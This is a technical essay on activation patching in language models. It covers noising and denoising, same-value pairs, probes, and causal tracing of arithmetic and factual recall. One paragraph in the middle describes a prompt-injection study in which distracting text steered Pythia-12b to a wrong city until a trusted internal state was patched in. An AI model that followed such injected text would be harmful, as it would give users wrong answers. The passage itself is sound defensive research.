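Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the two directions. Let $Y$ be the logit difference, "restored" the corrupted run with one clean output, and "damaged" the clean run with one corrupted output. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is

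$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{damaged}} - Y_{\text{restored}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is zero if the effect of changing the component and the effect of changing everything else add together. With the scores in the Nobel table, it is 1 for the first head and 0 for both the neuron and the added head.

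Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correlation between the two rankings was 0.509 with corrupted prompts in which no name repeats, and 0.919 with corrupted prompts that swapped the names.

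The head with the highest score under denoising copies a name to the end of the sentence. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting its output in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, so it ranked twelfth under noising. Previous-token heads, which do the same kind of copying as the first head in the Nobel circuit, had almost no effect under denoising and a clear effect under noising. Duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has occurred before, gave the same results. A head that copies and a head that compares tokens can therefore show the same pattern in both tests.

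Comparing replacement with deletion does not distinguish carrying from computing either. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) measure the mean squared change in the logit difference when they replace a component's output with one from a similar prompt, and again when they set it to zero. If replacement causes the larger change, they classify the component as a channel that transports content. In a factual recall task on GPT-2 small, the first layer's MLP at the answer position had a replacement score 2.31 times its deletion score. This method ranked it first of 24 groups of components, while three standard importance measures ranked it between ninth and thirteenth. But the content a component "transports" can include content it has just computed. In the XOR network, the MLP and R would get identical scores, because R's output matches the MLP's under either intervention.

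### Redundant components

A theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows how patching and removal can give different results for components that share a task. In its idealised model, several components add their contributions to a total, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Khemais calls these components "carriers" whether or not they compute anything.

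Let component $i$ contribute $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$, where $\beta_i$ is a fixed weight. Patching it from a donor input $x_A$ into a run on a receiver input $x_B$ changes the total by

$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)]$$

while removing it from the run on $x_B$ changes the total by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Patching a component therefore measures the effect of the difference in its activation between two inputs, while removing it measures the effect of its activation on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small.

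For any number of components above one, Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one of them flips the answer but removing any one does not. In an example with three components and a constant of 0.5, each component contributes −0.5 on the receiver, so the total is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. On the donor, each contributes 1, so the total is 3.5.

- Patching one component replaces −0.5 with 1. The total rises to +0.5 and the answer flips.
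- Removing one component replaces −0.5 with 0. The total rises only to −0.5 and the answer stays the same.
- Removing all three leaves the constant of +0.5, and the answer flips.

Removing one component leaves the decision unchanged but halves the margin, which a continuous measure such as the logit difference would show. On that measure, each patch would have an effect of only 0.33, because it closes 1.5 of a gap of 4.5, even though it flips the answer. The disagreement arises without any self-repair, because the other components contribute exactly what they did before.

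The proof covers only the idealised model, with its additive contributions and linear readout. Khemais checked the prediction on small transformers trained on a synthetic task where a marker indicates whether to look up a displayed key directly or decode it first. In one of these networks, patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped the answer 85% of the time, with a median effect of 1.043. After Khemais edited the weights to remove the relevant directions at that site, the network still answered 57% of the receiver-type inputs correctly.

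This confirms that a site can be sufficient under patching without being necessary, but it is weaker support for the theorem's account of redundancy. The search had found just one sufficient site in that network, so the result does not show that several components can each flip the answer. The construction also does not explain an effect above 1, because with $n$ components, each patch closes only $1/n$ of the gap. Finally, the theorem does not specify how a component obtains its value $\alpha_i(x)$. Three heads that copy the same finished answer would fit the construction as well as three MLPs that each compute it separately.

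## Finding which variable a state carries, by layer and token position

Patching scores for every layer and token position can show where and when information moves, although a single score cannot show what happened at the patched site. Changing the prompts then helps identify which variable is moving.

### Reading a sweep

The XOR network is small enough to patch at every layer and position. Head M copies $a$ from position 1 to position 2, the MLP there turns $a$ and $b$ into $V$, and head R copies $V$ to position 3. The table gives the effect of restoring the whole residual state at one position, again with (1, 0) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one.

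| Stage at which the state is restored | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After M | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When M acts, the effect falls at position 1 and rises at position 2. When R acts, it falls at position 2 and rises at position 3. The MLP doesn't change the effect at position 2, which is 1 both before and after it. The sweep therefore shows the two steps that only move information but doesn't show the MLP, which is the only step that computes.

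Position 1 still holds $a$ after M has acted, so a fall to 0 does not mean that the state has lost the variable.

In a large model the handover is usually gradual, because heads in several layers do the copying. Suppose heads in layers 5, 6 and 7 each copy a third of a signal to the last position, and the logit difference depends linearly on the total. After layer 5, restoring the source position has an effect of 2/3, since the heads in layers 6 and 7 have not yet copied from it, and restoring the last position has an effect of 1/3. After layer 6, the two effects are reversed. Flip rates can make the same handover look sudden, because a patch that closes less than half of the gap never flips the answer when the two runs have equal and opposite logit differences.

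The effect in the Gemma-3-4B conditional-rule experiment follows this general pattern, fading at the number before it peaks at the last token. Sweeps over the tokens of a subject's name in factual-recall research show a similar pattern.

### Whole states and single outputs

Patching the residual state after layer 20 replaces the sum of the embedding and everything that twenty layers have added to it. A high effect shows that some part of this sum matters, but that part may have been added at layer 3. Patching the output of one component replaces only one term of the sum. In the XOR network, the position-2 state after the MLP holds $a$, $b$ and $V$, while the MLP's output holds only $V$.

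The two kinds of patch can give very different scores in the same model. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Replacing the full residual stream with its clean values restored about 100% of the prediction at every layer. Any such model would give this result, because a patch of all positions after one layer always scores 1, but they interpreted it as consistent with a highly distributed representation. Patching single heads restored much less. On a second synthetic task, the best positive score for a head was 13.2%, and two other heads scored −18.5% and −25.5%, meaning their clean outputs pushed the corrupted prediction further from the clean one.

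A sweep over whole states is therefore better for following information across layers and token positions, and a sweep over component outputs is better for finding what a particular layer added. To identify which variable a state carries, either sweep needs prompts that differ in some variables and agree in others.

### Same-value pairs

A same-value pair is two prompts with different inputs but the same value of the variable under test. In the XOR network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are such a pair because $V$ is 1 in both. Suppose we run the network on (1, 0), where the logit difference is +1, and insert activations from a donor run on (0, 1).

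| Site replaced | Value inserted | Resulting $V$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of M | $a = 0$ | 0 XOR 0 = 0 | −1 |
| Embedding of $b$ | $b = 1$ | 1 XOR 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Output of the MLP | $V = 1$ | 1 | +1 |
| Output of R | $V = 1$ | 1 | +1 |
| Position-2 state before the MLP | $a = 0$, $b = 1$ | 0 XOR 1 = 1 | +1 |

M, the MLP and R all scored 1 on the earlier pair, in which $V$ changed. On the same-value pair, replacing M's output still flips the answer even though $V$ is the same in both prompts, so M's output must carry something other than $V$. Replacing the output of the MLP or R does not change the answer. Since the MLP comes before R, $V$ first appears in the MLP's output.

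A patch that has no effect is informative only at a site where patching does have an effect when $V$ changes. Patching the position-1 state after M has acted also leaves the answer unchanged, but only because nothing later in the model uses that state.

The last row of the table shows that this test alone cannot distinguish a state that already holds $V$ from one that holds only the bits needed to compute it. The position-2 state before the MLP contains both bits and no usable $V$, yet replacing it leaves the answer unchanged too. The patch replaces both bits together with the donor's, and the MLP combines them into the same $V$ as before.

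Let $s$ be the value at a site, and suppose that the later components compute $V$ from $s$ alone, so $V = g(s)$. A same-value donor supplies a different value $s'$ with $g(s') = g(s)$, so the answer cannot change. If the site holds only part of what the model needs, then $V = g(s, r)$, where $r$ is the part stored elsewhere. The patch combines the donor's $s'$ with the original $r$, and $V$ may change. A same-value pair therefore tests whether a site holds everything that determines $V$, in any form. A site that held the sum $a + b$ would also pass on every such pair, although no linear readout can recover $V$ from that sum.

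There are several ways to narrow down which variable a state carries. If the terms of the state can be patched separately, doing so settles the XOR case, since replacing M's output alone flips the answer. One can also compare linear readouts before and after the MLP, or compare the vectors themselves. The position-2 state before the MLP differs between (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas the output of R is identical. But a difference between vectors shows only that the state holds more than $V$. The position-2 state after the MLP also differs between these inputs, because it still contains both bits alongside $V$.

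*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) identifies the information in an activation vector by searching for inputs that produce nearly the same vector. Whatever those inputs have in common is the information the activation holds. The method trains a second network to propose candidate inputs, then runs the original model on them to measure how close their activations are to the starting one.

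One example from Huang and colleagues is a two-layer transformer that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string. Before the first layer's MLP, the inputs closest to a string with three g's all asked about the letter g, but some contained four g's. After the MLP, only inputs with three g's remained close. In the next layer, a head copied the result to the position where the model gives its answer. There, inputs that asked about other letters were also close if the count was three, so the identity of the letter had largely disappeared. They describe the MLP as making the count more prominent, so in this model the difference between carrying the count and computing it is a matter of degree.

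They then checked the route by patching head outputs cumulatively, using contrast strings that differed in a single character. After they patched the first-layer head at the queried letter, patching the second-layer head added almost nothing. When they patched the second-layer head first, it produced the whole effect and the first-layer head added nothing. This shows that the later head depends entirely on the earlier one for the count. The results would be the same if the earlier head had only passed on a count from somewhere else.

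### Arithmetic in language models

Addition provides many same-value pairs, because different pairs of numbers can have the same sum. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used such pairs to study how models answer questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They patched the outputs of MLPs and whole attention blocks at every layer and position, first with random operands and then with operands that gave the same result, such as 14 and 18 in place of 25 and 7.

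With random operands, the effect was high in the first layer's MLP at each of the two operands. At the last token, it was also high in the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. With operands that gave the same result, the early MLPs and the attention blocks kept their effect, but that of the late MLPs dropped sharply.

Comparing their score for a patch at site $z$ across the two settings requires some care. Let $r$ be the result for the donor prompt and $r'$ the result for the prompt being run. Let $P$ be a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it.

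$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

If the two results are the same, this reduces to $(x-1)^2/2x$, where $x$ is the factor by which the patch multiplies the probability of the shared result. The score is 0 if the probability doesn't change and 0.25 if it halves or doubles. If the results differ, the score can be far larger, because the donor's result often starts with a probability close to 0.

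Stolfo and colleagues therefore also compared the late MLPs' share of the indirect effect across models. They summed $\log(IE+1)$ over the last-token MLPs in the later half of the network and divided the result by the same sum over all MLPs. Besides GPT-J, they tested Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. The table gives the share for each model.

| Donor's operands | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat |
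|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Chosen to give the same result | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The MLP in the XOR network produces this pattern. The late MLPs affect the answer when the result changes but hardly at all when only the operands change, so their output depends mainly on the result.

The attention blocks behave like M. If a single block delivered both operands in full, a same-result donor would supply two new operands with the same sum, and the answer would stay the same. The effect persists, which suggests that each block delivers only part of the information, so a patch mixes operands from the two prompts, such as 25 from one and 18 from the other. The persistence also counts against the possibility that the model adds the numbers at an earlier token and attention only moves the sum, because the effect of attention should then have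 dropped as well. A block could still contain a single head that carries a partial result, since Stolfo and colleagues did not patch heads separately.

In a number retrieval task, the prompt states how many of each of two items someone has and then asks about one of them, so the model only has to find the answer in the prompt. The late MLPs' share in GPT-J was 8.7% on this task, so their large share in arithmetic does not come simply from producing a number. Their share in factual recall was 4.2%.

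The late MLPs probably don't all have the same function. With random operands, the largest effects were in layers 19 and 20. With same-result operands, the small remaining effects were largest in layers 14 to 18, where the MLPs may still be processing the operands. Some of the later MLPs could also be boosting a result that an earlier one computed, and a same-result pair would not reveal this.

Later work supports the view that the last token does the arithmetic. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted the flow of information in Llama-3-8B on problems of the form $A + B + C$:

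1. They replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with its average over many problems that had the same token at that position. The state could then contain nothing specific about the other numbers.
2. For the next two layers, they let the last token read from all the others, but did not let the others read from one another.
3. In the remaining layers, they cut the last token off from everything except itself and the marker at the start of the text.

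The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. No token before the last had access to both $A$ and $B$, so the model must have combined them at the last token rather than computing the partial sum $A + B$ earlier and passing it on.

This shows that computing at the last token is sufficient, but the unrestricted model may still use other routes. The method also worked less well on some simpler problems. The restricted Llama-3-8B solved 85.4% of the two-number additions and 71.0% of the multiplications that the full model could solve. For multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was only 50.3%. On these tasks the models apparently rely on information that the restrictions remove.

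Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B, mostly by a different method. They applied the model's unembedding to the last token's state after each attention block and each MLP, to see which word the state would predict. The operands appeared as the top prediction only after attention blocks, on average around layer 21. For larger sums, the correct result became prominent around layers 35 to 40, with a final jump in layer 44.

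These predictions show what is readable, but not what the model uses. For example, the operator had an effect more than twenty layers before this readout could reliably find it. The plus sign became readable after the attention block in layer 37, but when Baeumel and colleagues swapped attention outputs between addition and subtraction prompts, the swap at layer 14 already reduced the probability of the correct result by more than 30%.

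### A state that carries the question

A donor prompt can also differ in two variables, so that each hypothesis about the patched state predicts a different answer. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this with tasks where a model retrieves something from a text. One prompt might contain a story about Bob in Paris and ask for the main character's name, while another contains a different story and asks for the city. They copied the residual state at the last token from the second prompt into a run on the first.

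If the state holds nothing relevant yet, the model should still answer "Bob". If it holds the finished answer, the model should name the city in the donor's story. If it holds only the question, the model should apply that question to the story in its own prompt and answer "Paris", which isn't the correct answer to either prompt.

All three outcomes occurred in Pythia-2.8b, at different depths. Patches before layer 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model used the original story to answer the donor's question, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. After layer 27, the model gave the donor's answer, assigning it over 80% of the probability it normally assigns to a correct answer.

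Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 datasets that covered question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern completion and code. Among the 106 model-dataset pairs in which the model could do the task reliably, request-patching reached at least 70% of the normal probability in 98. It worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests the state holds the meaning of the question and not its wording or position. The main exception was a simple pattern-completion task in large models. Variengien and Winsor suspect that these models process the request and retrieve the answer in overlapping layers, so no single layer separates the two.

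In Pythia-2.8b, request-patching went from complete failure at layer 14 to complete success at layer 15. Variengien and Winsor think that the model works out much of the question over several layers at the question's own tokens, and that the jump occurs when attention brings the result to the last token. The jump alone does not show that the model works out the question in layer 15. The last token carries the question at layer 16 and the answer after layer 27, so the model must retrieve the answer in between.

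An application to prompt injection amounts to a same-value test. Variengien and Winsor took the last token's state from one trusted prompt that asked for the city of a story and inserted it into prompts that asked the same question about different stories. Pythia-12b's accuracy only fell from 100% to 98%, so the state can't have been carrying the city from the trusted story. They then added text that distracted the model into naming a different city, which reduced its accuracy to 15.5%. Inserting the trusted state raised it to 97.5%.

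Thavarasa and Sukumar used the same principle to find out what the last token carries in their conditional-rule task. In the basic prompt, the number is greater than 5, so the condition is true and the answer is "dog". One donor keeps the condition true but reverses the rule's outputs, so its answer is "cat". Another reverses the outputs and makes the condition false, so its answer is "dog". Only the second donor should change the basic prompt's answer to "cat" if the last token's state carries the truth value, and only the first should if it carries the answer word.

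In Gemma-3-4B, the effect of patching at layers 20 to 22 depended on the donor's truth value. The first donor flipped none of the answers, and the second flipped 97% to 100%. At layer 23, the first donor flipped 99% and the second flipped 0%. A donor that changed only the number would not have revealed this transition, because it changes both the truth value and the answer word. Similar donors can separate a name's position from the name itself in indirect object identification.

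These results don't fully establish that the earlier state holds a truth value. The state might instead hold the number, which later components compare with 5. The flips would be the same either way, as with the position-2 state in the XOR network. Thavarasa and Sukumar point out that patching at the number itself has no effect by layer 20, but this would also be true if attention had copied the number to the last token. They also found that a learned truth direction accounts for 0.67 of the change in the logit difference, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. This is better evidence, though a direction that separates numbers above 5 from the rest could partly represent size.

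They acknowledge that a patch between prompts with different thresholds would settle the matter, and that they did not run one. For example, one could take the state for the number 6 under the rule "greater than 5" and insert it into a prompt with the rule "greater than 7". The condition would still come out true if the state stored a truth value, but false if it stored only the number 6. However, it would also come out true if the state stored both the number and the old threshold, so this test would not rule out every alternative.

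### Decodable quantities that a route does not transmit

It is tempting to settle such questions by training a linear probe on the state. If the probe recovers the truth value, or an intermediate step of a calculation, the model seems to have computed it for later use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this inference on a task with a known formula. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, a model has to output the corresponding digit of $N$ in base $B$:

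$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 255/16, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15. Judging by the formula, a model might compute $B^D$, the quotient, the rounded quotient and the remainder, in that order.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting points. Average accuracy was 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases not seen in training. In the prompts they analysed, the $D$ token comes after $N$ and $B$, so its states can contain information about all three. Linear probes recovered $B^D$ from these states with an $R^2$ of 1.00, and both versions of the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A linear regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients. These results fit a model that computes the quotient at the $D$ token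 and sends it to the output.

To test that account, they patched what the output positions read from the $D$ token at every layer, while leaving the $D$ token's own states unchanged. Each donor prompt differed from the original in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer.

| What differs in the donor | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
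| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the donor has $N = 100$ instead of 255, with the same $B$ and $D$, so its rounded quotient is 6. If the output relied on a quotient from the $D$ token, the answer should have changed from 15 to 6, but changing $N$ had no effect. The result for $B$ likewise rules out $B^D$, which would have changed with the base. The output depends on the $D$ token for information about which digit to report.

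A probe can recover a variable that a later component does not use, because the two may read different directions of the same state. Let the state be $h = (q, d)$, where $q$ is the quotient and $d$ is the digit position. A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers $q$ perfectly. A later head whose value matrix reads only the second coordinate passes on $d$, and if its attention weights do not depend on $q$ either, its output is the same whatever $q$ is.

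A quantity can also be decodable without the model having learned to compute it. The intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable in the untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as after training. Darade and Thorat attribute this to the architecture, the tokenisation and the structure of the data. They also point out that an MLP uses the same weights at every token position. An MLP that helps calculate the answer at the output may therefore produce related quantities at the $D$ token as a by-product.

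The layers at which the output reads from the $D$ token don't match the probe results either. Blocking these reads in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, although the quotient was still highly decodable there. Blocking them in only the first two layers reduced accuracy to 73.08%, but the quotient was most decodable later, at layer 2.

Darade and Thorat use "computed" to mean that a quantity causally contributes to the answer, which is stricter than the definition of a computing component used here. Under the definition here, an MLP at the $D$ token could count as computing a quotient by turning $N$, $B$ and $D$ into a usable one, even if no later component reads the result. Their experiment shows that the output does not use such a quotient from the $D$ token, but leaves open whether the model calculates one. In a search for a smaller set of attention routes, information about $N$, $B$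 and $D$ reached the output mostly by separate paths, and these routes alone preserved 93.40% accuracy. The model may therefore carry out something like the formula at the output positions, but Darade and Thorat did not analyse what happens inside them.

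## Subject tokens in factual recall

The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" does not name the city, so to complete it with "Seattle", a language model must have some component that gets the city from the landmark's name. Meng and colleagues looked for this step in GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They found a high effect at the last token of the subject's name. This effect alone does not show whether the model retrieves the fact there or only holds the subject's identity there for later components to use.

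### Restoring states after adding noise

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and cut each one off just before the answer. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, using ten noise samples per statement. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

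They then restored one clean residual state at a time and recorded how much probability came back. States at the last token of the prompt had a large effect in the last layers, as they must in any model. The new finding was a second peak in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring the state there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, or 47% of the total effect.

To find out which components produced this peak, they restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. The table gives the highest average effect of each at the last subject token.

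| What they restored | Number of layers | Peak effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual state | 1 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| MLP outputs | 10 in a row | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs | 10 in a row | 1.6 points | 9% |

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten adjacent MLPs or attention blocks at once, because restoring a single one generally had a negligible effect. They mention the number of layers only in an appendix. It is fair to compare the MLP effect of 6.6 with the attention effect of 1.6, since both come from restoring ten layers, but not with the state's effect of 8.7. The MLP peak is centred on layer 17 and covers layers 13 to 22, whereas the state after layer 15 contains nothing from layers 16 to 22. The results therefore don't show that MLPs account for three quarters of the state's effect, or that the MLP in layer 17 retrieves the fact.

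The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. In the same appendix, Meng and colleagues write that restoring the best state raises the probability to 15.0% on average, which would be an effect of 6.5 points rather than 8.7. The sizes also depend on the corruption method, since Zhang and Nanda found much higher MLP peaks with noise than with swapped tokens.

Some examples differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it is mainly "Madame". In these cases, part of the name seems to be enough for the model to recall the fact.

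### Two explanations for the peak

The last subject token is the first position at which the model can have the whole name. A high effect there fits two accounts of how the model gets from "Space Needle" to "Seattle":

- The MLPs at "Needle" retrieve facts about the landmark, including its city. Attention later copies the city to the last token.
- Attention brings "Space" and "Needle" together, and the resulting state identifies the landmark. The last token reads this identity, and later components find the city.

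The patching score is the same whether the state carries the city, as in the first account, or only the name, as in the second. A same-value pair, such as two landmarks in Seattle, would not distinguish the accounts either.

The high score for MLP outputs makes the first account more plausible but does not establish it, because an MLP might write a clearer representation of the landmark's identity rather than facts about it.

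The causal mask rules out one version of the first account. When the subject comes first, the state at "Needle" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is in downtown" or "was designed by", so the model cannot yet have selected the city as the answer. At most, it has retrieved several facts, including the city.

### Severing the MLPs

Meng and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out whether MLPs at the last subject token have work left to do after a given layer:

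1. Run the noised prompt and store the outputs of all MLPs at the last subject token.
2. Run it again, restore the clean state at that token after one layer, and measure the effect.
3. Repeat this, but hold the MLPs at that token at their stored outputs, so that they cannot respond to the restored state.
4. Compare the two effects at each layer.
5. Do the same with the attention outputs in place of the MLP outputs.

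Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but left most of the effect of states in higher layers intact. Freezing attention produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

The XOR network shows why this comparison adds something to the plain score. There, an MLP at position 2 computes $V$ from the bits $a$ and $b$, and head R copies $V$ to the answer position. With (1, 0) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, we freeze the MLP's output at its corrupted value of 0.

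| State restored at position 2 | Effect with the MLP active | Effect with the MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 1 | 0 |
| After the MLP | 1 | 1 |

Restoring the state before the MLP puts $a = 1$ next to $b = 0$, but the frozen MLP still writes 0, and R copies that 0 to the answer. Restoring the state after the MLP supplies $V = 1$ directly, so freezing the MLP makes no difference.

By the same reasoning, an early state at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL affects the answer mainly through later MLPs at that token. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the second account, in which the name is only carried forward at that token from the earliest layers.

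The experiment does not show that those MLPs compute the fact. The table would be identical if the MLP in the XOR network only copied $a$ into the direction that R reads, even though a linear readout could already find $a$ in the MLP's input. But the experiment can detect some carriers. If a state already holds a signal at a quarter of its final strength, in the direction that later heads read, and an MLP adds the rest, freezing the MLP would leave an effect of 0.25. A complete loss of effect is therefore evidence against amplification, but the MLP could still be a carrier that re-encodes the signal.

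The experiment also doesn't identify a particular MLP, because it freezes all the MLPs at that token together. It doesn't show what they retrieve or whether they use the relation, such as "is in downtown".

The lack of a gap for attention suggests that attention at the last subject token adds little once the clean state is in place, but it doesn't show how information about the rest of the name reached that token. Step 2 restores only one token, so the other tokens of the name remain noisy. Heads at the last subject token can draw only noisy information from them, whether or not the experimenter freezes those heads. Similarly, in the XOR network, head M brings $a$ to position 2 and scores 1, yet freezing M has no effect on a state restored after M has acted.

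Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in an encoding of the subject and adds memorized properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. The first proposal fits the severing results, but the conjecture about storage needs tests on the weights.

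### Severing in other models

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the experiment on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used 501 facts that the model predicts correctly. Freezing the MLPs at the last subject token again removed much of the effect of early states, and the gap between the frozen and unfrozen results shrank after layer 8. Freezing attention did not change the effect. They chose layers 3 to 8 as the critical range and later edited those layers.

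In GPT-J, restoring the attention outputs of the earliest layers had a strong effect at the last subject token. The paper's explanation is that attention recognises the name and joins its parts. If so, those heads would behave like M, which delivers part of the MLP's input.

The same pattern is sharper in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each kind of component, they severed the layer where the patching effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared in four of the models, to the nearest percent.

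| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

In the two Qwen-based models, however, other tests suggested that attention matters. Restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a large effect. Zeroing the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers sharply reduced the share of subject-related words among the model's top 50 predictions. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing fails to suppress attention properly, and that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

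Early attention in Qwen may gather the tokens of the name for the MLPs to use, a simpler explanation that does not involve stored facts. M in the XOR network only moves one bit, yet it gives all three results: restoring its output has an effect of 1, freezing it makes no difference once the state after it is in place, and setting its output to zero breaks the answer on the clean prompt. Choe and colleagues' experiments do not exclude this explanation for Qwen, because none of them compares what is readable before and after attention acts.

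The difference between families is not absolute either. Early attention also had a clear effect in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it in Llama-3.2-3B reduced the subject-related predictions.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Severing tests what happens at the subject, but not when the result reaches the last token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested the timing in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking the last token's attention to chosen positions, which leaves the states at those positions unchanged. They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

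Attention from the last token to selected earlier tokens was blocked by setting the weights to zero in a window of layers around each layer in turn, nine layers wide in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this mattered most came earlier. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and then information about the subject.

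The drops do not measure everything the subject contributes. Information can reach the last token before the blocked window, or pass through a token in between. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to reduce this leakage, but they acknowledge that some may remain.

#### Enriching the subject

Geva and colleagues next examined what the state at the last subject token contains. They applied the model's unembedding to the state, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in a set of words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "suit" and "Stark".

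The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL reduced the share in layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

This goes further than the severing experiment because it measures what becomes readable. Words related to the name are hard to read from the embeddings and much easier to read from later layers. This increase in readability depends mainly on early MLPs, as we would expect if they compute a set of attributes from the name.

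The unembedding is only one readout, and Geva and colleagues note that it is approximate, especially in early layers. A different linear readout might find the attributes in earlier layers. Deleting ten MLP outputs may also damage the state in other ways, so the 88% is not a reliable measure of how many attributes those MLPs supplied.

#### Extracting the answer

The last token still has to get one attribute from this state. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each attention block's output at the last token and checked whether its top word matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, the two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The rate for attention outputs fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other tokens.

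The attention blocks raise the answer's rank rather than just forwarding the subject's top-ranked word. When the answer ranked first in the attention output, its average rank in the subject's own state was 999.5.

Another test examines whether attention needs only the subject's name. Geva and colleagues replaced the subject states that attention reads with states from earlier layers, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Extraction therefore depends on processing at the subject's tokens, although the earliest states may also lack a fully assembled name.

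Whether these heads carry or compute the answer depends on the readout. A head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix, and a linear readout could do the same. So if the city is already linearly readable from the subject's state, converting it into the direction for "Seattle" counts as carrying. But a head that chooses the city rather than the architect computes which attribute is selected, because that choice depends on the relation, even if the head copies the attribute's content.

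Some heads also seem to encode facts in their own matrices. For 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose matrix has the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. The analysis uses token embeddings in place of the states that the heads read, so it shows what the matrices could contribute but doesn't measure what they do on a particular prompt.

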